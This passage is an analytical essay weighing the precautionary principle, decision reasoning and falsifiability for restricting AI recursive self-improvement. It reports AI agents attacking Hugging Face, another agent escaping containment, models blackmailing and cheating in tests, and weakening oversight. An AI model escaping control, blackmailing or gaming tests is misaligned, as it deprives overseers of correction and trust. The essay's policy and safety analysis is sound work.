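Much of the argument for early restriction resembles the precautionary principle, the idea that people should take precautions against a serious danger before science has confirmed it. Under a weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A strong version, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998 as the Wingspread Declaration, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Brakel's call to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe is close to the Wingspread version.

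In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Letting AI build its successors might end in a loss of control, but nobody can prove that a ban would be safe either. A ban might delay a cure for a deadly disease, or let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first, which is Amodei's reason for rejecting a halt.

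Sunstein argues that the principle still seems helpful because people look at only some of the risks. They fear losing what they have more than they value possible gains, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. After July 2026, people could easily picture an AI agent breaking into a company, but nobody could name the people harmed by the lack of a medicine that hadn't been discovered yet.

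In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein called the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible. Premise 2 needs only this version, under which a lack of proof that a runaway is coming is no reason to refuse a safeguard that imposes little burden. The remaining question is which safeguards meet that condition.

Sunstein later proposed narrower principles that avoid his own objection. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should spend money now to keep the option of preventing it later. This Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle puts quasi-option value into legal terms. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds for special precautions against the worst cases when catastrophe is possible: people sometimes underrate the expected value of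 catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and risks with unknown probabilities differ from risks with known ones.

Continuous access for evaluators, a tested procedure for pausing research in data centres, and a law that officials can activate quickly would all preserve the ability to stop without imposing a ban. They would satisfy the Irreversible Harm principle while giving up much less than stopping now would. An advocate of stopping now has to reply that this option would expire before anyone used it, so the dispute again depends on q.

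The word "irreversible" can also be too broad. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein noted that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time doesn't run backwards. If a ban delays medical research for a year, that year and the people who died in it are gone for good. He suggested that the word might refer to the value of staying flexible, or to losses that are unique and different in kind from others. Permanent loss of human control over AI would fit both meanings. A delayed medicine is a grave loss, but people can still change the policy that delayed it.

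### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when precaution is rational. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, borrowed from John Rawls's account of maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious for most of life, but Gardiner thought it reasonable under these conditions:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
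- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic threats, and not merely conceivable ones.

Some of the conditions fit a runaway fairly well. Estimates of its probability exist but are poor, and almost everyone would find a permanent loss of control unacceptable. Whether a runaway is a realistic threat depends on premises 1 to 4, but the measured feedback loop is close enough to sustaining itself that a runaway is more than merely conceivable.

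The condition about gains fits the narrow demand better than the broad one. Under the narrow demand, people would still get nearly everything AI offers as long as someone directed the research, so caution would mean giving up little. Under the broad demand, they would give up much more, and a patient waiting for a treatment may care a lot about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. Maximin also needs a cautious choice that guarantees a minimum, and a country that stops alone guarantees very little if its rivals carry on.

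Philosophers have disputed whether Gardiner's conditions capture what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture it better than any single principle, and that ranking precautionary principles by strength makes little sense. For AI, this points to separate measures for separate dangers, such as waiting periods for new models, sealed networks and audits, rather than a single ban covering all of them.

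### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The more serious worry is that this kind of reasoning could justify anything. If L were ten billion instead of 1,000, a one-in-100-million chance of a runaway would give an expected loss of 100, enough to justify a restriction that itself causes a loss of 20. With a large enough L, any probability above zero would justify the restriction. The same reasoning could also rule out a ban, because the ban might have a one-in-100-million chance of stopping a discovery that would have saved humanity from something else.

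A rule that forbids any increase in the chance of catastrophe fares no better. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off at all between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. People accept such trade-offs constantly. For example, air travel makes a pandemic slightly more likely to spread, but few people would ban it for that reason. Stefánsson adds that how people interpret the results will depend on what they already believe, and someone who thinks catastrophic risks should never be traded for ordinary goods may not find them troubling.

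Advocates can answer that their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. METR's 2025 panel gave a large speed-up a chance that was far from tiny, but the p in the regret table is the chance that people permanently lose control. If the chance of a self-sustaining process were 25%, and the chance that it ended in a permanent loss of control were 20%, p would be 5%. If the chance of it ending that way were only 4%, p would be 1%, and waiting would be better than restricting at a loss of 20. Nobody has good evidence for how likely such a process is to end in a permanent loss of control. Still, the complaint about tiny probabilities applies only to estimates of p far below 1%.

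A decision-maker can also give bad outcomes extra weight without letting them decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends versions of the precautionary principle that pay more attention, but not exclusive attention, to the worst case. It bases them on a wish to avoid risk, not on a dislike of unknown odds. Someone who treated a 5% chance of a runaway as if it were 10% would restrict unless q was above 0.82, instead of 0.61. She would be much more cautious than an ordinary cost-benefit analyst but could still say what evidence would change her mind. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* favors expected values over the precautionary principle but still concludes that new and transformative technologies justify a lot of caution.

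### The narrow demand and the broad one

The regret table leads to different conclusions about the two demands because the losses from meeting them differ so much. The narrow demand, for human direction, would change little of what companies currently do. If meeting it meant a loss of 2 instead of 20, and p were 5%, restricting now would be better unless q were above 0.96.

But the narrow ban may prevent few runaways, since research could become self-sustaining under human direction. If the ban prevented only one runaway in ten, the break-even q would return to 0.61, and if it prevented fewer than one in 25, it would not be worth having. The reasoning therefore supports the narrow ban as a precaution that sacrifices little, and more strongly if "human direction" is defined in a way that an evaluator can test.

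The ban is also somewhat more burdensome than it looks, because it will start to hurt companies on the day AI can build a successor unaided. Passing it now is therefore much like setting a trigger at full automation. But passing it now lets legislators agree before anyone has a product to lose, and it means that when the day comes, companies have to ask for permission to continue instead of governments having to find a reason to stop them.

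The broad demand is to restrict any use of AI in AI research. If that restriction meant a loss of 100, waiting would be better, because its expected loss is 50 even with no prospect of a warning. Restriction would have the smaller expected loss only if p exceeded 10%, and at a p of 20%, only if q were below about 0.56. Minimax regret would still favor the broad ban, because 100 is less than half of 1,000, but it would do so even if a runaway were almost impossible. So the decision reasoning alone doesn't support the broad demand. Someone could hold it consistently only by believing both that a permanent loss of control is quite likely and that a usable warning is not.

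## Whether any evidence could count against the argument

If AI research shows no sign of speeding up, an advocate of early restriction can say the danger hasn't arrived yet. If it does speed up, she can say there is almost no time left to respond. She wants the same restriction in both cases, so no observation could lead her to drop it. Her reasoning would also have justified the restriction at any earlier date. If clear signs always come late, people had as much reason to act without them in 2023, in 2019, or in 1965, when Good described his ultraintelligent machine.

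The timing of two statements seems to fit this charge. Brakel called for immediate limits more than five weeks before METR published its measurement of Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute's November statement came after the measurement. METR's finding gave the institute a new reason for a demand it had already made. That is not a fault in itself, since METR found what the institute expected. The charge is about what the institute would have asked for if METR had found no speed-up.

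### What the critics object to

The phrase "functionally unfalsifiable" comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three, who run the AI company Mechanize, were responding to a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI built with current methods will acquire alien goals and kill everyone. They want the theory to make predictions about systems that already exist, and say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that nobody has built.

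Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly, but list blackmail and cheating in tests as signs of alien drives. They compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. The cookies are compatible with a plot to poison the office, but nobody believes in the plot without specific evidence. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, objected to Barnett and colleagues' insistence that only empirical evidence should count.

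Barnett and colleagues criticize a theory about what AI will want, whereas the point-of-no-return argument is about speed and control. The part of their essay that applies to the point-of-no-return argument is their objection to a sharp line between "before" and "after". Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers get one try, because they can test their methods only on AI too weak to resist. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long period between "before" and "after". They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool and far too weak to take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, and that people will see problems and correct them.

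That prediction had a small test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI identified and contained the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face, but another of its agents escaped in September. These events support the claim that failures show up while people can still act, but they are weaker evidence that each repair makes the next failure less likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability using similar past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Insurers have records of past accidents, and astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable records or theory, which leaves personal judgement. In a 2022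 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more by 2100, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

You can't tell from track records who is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, you would have to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. So a person who habitually exaggerates rare dangers can have an excellent record. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of such dangers with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 he calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every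 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could check his figure.

Other critics object to banning something that doesn't exist. BOL News reported that, by the companies' own account, the fully autonomous RSI that Bengio wants to ban isn't happening. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be*, published in June 2026, complained that Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI rested on anecdotes and on the word "could". It noted that people, not AI, had come up with recent advances such as reasoning models and better ways of connecting models to tools. But governments sometimes ban things in advance. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had stationed any there. An advance ban needs a reason to expect what it prohibits, and the dispute is over whether any evidence could weaken that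 reason.

### How much a quiet year should count

Anyone who would raise their estimate of the risk after a finding must lower that estimate if the finding doesn't come. Otherwise they would expect their estimate to rise on average, and it should have been higher from the start.

Suppose that before METR reported, an advocate put the chance of a runaway at 20% and the chance that METR would find a doubling at one in four. If a doubling would raise her estimate to 35%, a report of no doubling should lower it to 15%, because her original 20% should equal the weighted average of the two, a quarter of 35% plus three quarters of 15%. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez reported that some experts who had thought RSI was further off changed their minds in November after reading METR's findings. To be consistent, those experts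 must treat the opposite result as evidence against the danger.

In this example the fall is smaller than the rise because the advocate did not expect a doubling so soon. "Not yet" is therefore a fair answer to one quiet year, but it becomes less convincing with each further quiet year. If a visible speed-up has a 25% chance of appearing in any year when the danger is real and a 5% chance when it isn't, five quiet years lower a 20% estimate that the danger is real to about 7%.

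Premise 2, that clear signs come late, weakens this effect. If the signs have a 10% chance of appearing each year even when the danger is real, five quiet years lower the estimate only to 16%. If the signs are no more likely with the danger than without it, quiet years don't lower the estimate, but a speed-up can't raise it either. So an advocate who holds the absolute form of premise 2, that signs never give useful warning, can't also cite METR's doubling as a sign of danger.

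### Why 2026 and not 2019?

The argument seems to justify a ban at any time because none of its five premises contains a date. An advocate can supply a date by saying how strong the feedback loop has become. Cunningham and colleagues estimated its strength at about 0.56 for the period up to spring 2026, and self-sustaining research needs a value above 1. In early 2025 there was hardly any effect to measure. Someone who relies on this estimate has a reason to act in 2026 that nobody had in 2019.

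She then has to say how close to 1 is too close, and people disagree about the current figure. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the estimate of 0.56 is right, it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. A rule that restricted research once the loop reached half the required strength would already apply on the 0.56 estimate but would be far from applying on Naam's. Naam adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Both estimates predate METR's report.

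The objection also weakens the broad demand more than the narrow one. A ban in 2019 on AI systems building their successors without human direction would have hindered almost no research, because no system could do it. But Google researchers were using neural networks to design other neural networks by 2017, and a ban on any use of AI in AI research would have outlawed their work almost a decade before anyone measured a doubling.

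### The record of earlier alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, and held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

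Evidence did count against OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2. The company had said that people might misuse the model, and it released the model in stages, which it described as an experiment. It checked for harm at each stage and ended the restriction when it found little. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented anything, but it isn't quite fair that GPT-2 became a joke about exaggerated danger.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio. No major laboratory paused, and companies trained far stronger systems over the next three years without a catastrophe. The paper *Technology Speed Limits* called the letter premature for that reason. But the signatories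 had warned of an uncontrolled race, not a disaster within six months, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the industry needed to set a slower pace. The letter's description of the race has held up better than its claim that a pause was urgent.

False alarms make a group's later warnings less persuasive, especially if people suspect that it would raise the alarm regardless of the danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a campaign group is careful, raising the alarm in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, and a 20% chance that it raises the alarm every time. Its first warning raises her estimate of a danger from 5% to 14%. If that warning proves false, her confidence that the group is careful falls to 29%, and its next warning raises a 5% estimate to only 6%. After a second false alarm, another warning would barely change her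 estimate.

A group can protect its credibility by sometimes announcing that it has looked at a new system and isn't worried. A group that never says when it would withdraw its warnings looks just like one that always warns of danger. This matters for the 2026 campaign because the institute and Bengio both backed the 2023 letter.

Predictions of rapid change have a mixed record too. In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalled someone now famous in Silicon Valley promising in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within eighteen months. Narayanan told him that worries about existential threats were "valid", but that bottlenecks would spread AI's effects over decades, a forecast that could also turn out to be wrong.

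### A decision isn't a hypothesis

Advocates can reply that a restriction is a decision, and that decisions don't need to be falsifiable. Buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. CSET's workshop report similarly says that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but still calls for preparation now.

The reply is only partly right. Even if the decision doesn't have to be testable, the risk estimate behind it has to change with the evidence. Insurers, for example, set their prices from records of fires, and a householder who couldn't learn anything about the chance of fire wouldn't know what the policy was worth.

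Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to track the evidence behind an estimate. He imagines someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief, the degree to which the evidence supports a star, is 1/6 because one face is known to have one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6 because only two faces are known to lack one. If asked for a single probability, she might say 1/3, because a third of the faces she has seen have stars.

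A single figure for AI risk can hide the same difference. Someone who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe. Or she may have almost no evidence, with a degree of support of 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.003 against it, and the rest assigned to ignorance. Both positions give a probability of 25%, but in the second, catastrophe is almost entirely plausible despite having little support, because there is also little evidence against it.

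Much of the dispute over unfalsifiability confuses Plausibility with Belief. Advocates who say that nobody can rule out a runaway are talking about Plausibility, while critics who say that nobody has shown one is coming are talking about Belief. The charge of unfalsifiability is justified when an advocate treats high Plausibility as high Belief, or refuses to count any finding as evidence against a runaway.

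Narayanan and Kapoor further object that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants the restriction has to justify the risk estimate behind it. One reader replied beneath their essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which requires the kind of estimate that they say nobody can make.

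Their later work is easier to reconcile with the advocates' position. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is zero but research could find out. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Evidence can therefore count against a speculative risk. The paper recommends early-warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which would help whichever side is right, and it calls for policymakers to be ready to change course.

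Narayanan and Kapoor also say their position would be harder to defend if AI spread through consequential work so fast that regulators couldn't step in until it was too late. AI has spread quickly through Anthropic's research. They could reply that AI spreads most easily in an AI company, and that hospitals and banks will take far longer. But the point-of-no-return argument is about what happens inside AI companies.

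### Waiting for proof has the same defect

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, introduced it by saying that people will just have to wait and see whether the singularity arrives. But if proof comes only after people have lost control, there will be no proof while a restriction could still work. A critic who would accept only an actual runaway as evidence therefore can't be persuaded in time. Two theories that predict the same events up to the point of no return are equally hard to test before then.

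Assurances of safety can be just as hard to check. For instance, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

Advocates add that critics change their standards as AI improves. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #155*, in February 2026, that people dismiss a development as science fiction, shrug when it happens, and then pick something else that they say will never happen. He cited the policy writer Dean Ball as saying that RSI was already under way. In November, a week after METR's report, Ball distinguished two kinds of recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. In weak recursion, a technology helps make more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, saw ample evidence of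 the weak kind at Anthropic but almost none of the strong kind, since people were probably still specifying the tasks.

Ball says what would count as strong recursion, which makes this look less like a moved goalpost. He already supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI companies, along with embedded evaluators and audits, without waiting for strong recursion to occur. He opposes a ban on using AI as an input to AI research, partly because companies rely on AI for their safety work. He therefore mostly agrees with Bengio on the narrow demand but disagrees sharply on the broad one.

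Ball also raises a testable doubt. METR ruled out growth in training computing power as the cause of the speed-up, but companies have also enormously expanded the computing power used by AI agents that write code and design experiments. If the speed-up depends on buying ever more of it, the self-improvement loop isn't yet sustaining itself.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to Anthropic's redactions, which came shortly before its share sale. An independent reviewer with access to the missing evidence could settle whether his suspicion is justified. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, goes further, claiming that fears of all-powerful AI have no basis in reality, though he grants that RSI is concerning on the face of it.

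Mowshowitz took METR's finding to mean that full RSI might be less than a year away if the trend continued. He said this might not happen if the estimates were wrong, progress hit a bottleneck, or the results mattered less than he expects. People could observe each of these.

### The premises one at a time

The argument is hard to test as a whole, but each of its premises is a separate claim about the world. For each premise, the table gives an observation that would count against it and where things stood in December 2026.

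| Premise | What would count against it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-driven research can become self-sustaining | Progress slows when a laboratory's computing stops growing, even though AI does most of the research | Open. The loop was at about half the required strength in spring, and the later doubling happened while computing was growing |
| 2. Clear signs come late | Outsiders confirm the next change of pace within a few months, while people still direct the research | Mixed. Confirmation took about 13 months, but people were still in charge |
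| 3. Oversight weakens as the process runs | People with AI assistance keep finding errors that testers have hidden, even as the agents improve | Partly supported. Human review thinned at one software company, and one leading model became harder to monitor, but nobody has shown an overall decline |
| 4. A response takes longer than the time left | A law is in force, and companies can carry out a rehearsed halt within days | Partly contradicted. Companies paused some work within weeks of incidents, but no law limits the use of AI to build AI |
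| 5. Nobody can undo the loss | People regain control after AI systems have escaped it on a large scale | Untested. Companies contained the escapes of 2026, which fell far short of a permanent loss of control |

Premise 5 is the hardest to test, because the decisive test would be the disaster itself. It is also close to true by definition. However, people can investigate whether a point of no return exists. If systems that sometimes resist control keep turning out to be correctable, as Barnett and colleagues expect, that is evidence against a sharp threshold. This evidence would be weaker for systems much more capable than any that people had corrected.

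The first four premises don't have this problem. Researchers could run the test of hidden errors with existing systems. The test for premise 1 would be expensive, and no company wants to hold its computing power constant, but a laboratory could try it on one research project.

### Which versions the charge defeats

The charge that no evidence could count against the argument defeats the version in which a year of slow progress means "not yet", a year of fast progress means "too late", and no sign can ever come in time. Anyone who holds this version can't consistently use METR's report as evidence, has no reason to prefer a ban in 2026 to one in 2019, and can't say when the ban should end.

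It weakens Chan and colleagues' proposal much less, because they want governments to prepare rules and emergency powers and activate them as evidence comes in. The proposal could still fail if premise 2 is right about how late that evidence arrives.

Bengio's narrow ban falls in between. A lot depends on how people read his condition that self-improvement "could" take AI systems beyond "meaningful" human oversight. If "meaningful" means something an evaluator can measure, such as how many hidden errors people catch, then good results would weaken his case. If "could" covers anything that nobody has ruled out, no result could count against it. The ban may still be worth having as a precaution in the second case, because it would require companies to give up little today, but its advocates would have to defend it on those grounds and stop presenting each new speed-up as confirmation.

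Brakel's version does allow the limit to be lifted if researchers find out how to make RSI safe. But the difficulties of Conitzer's working group suggest that people don't agree on what would meet that condition. Until someone writes the standard down, no evidence could lift the limit in practice, even though Brakel's demand is open to revision in principle.

An advocate can answer the charge by committing to a test before the results are in. More data for such tests is becoming available. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* in early December that OpenAI had published the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of its base models over time, and had suggested using it to track and pace progress. If the institute said now which future values would lead it to drop its demand, and sceptics said which would lead them to support that demand, neither side could later claim that every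 result supported its view.
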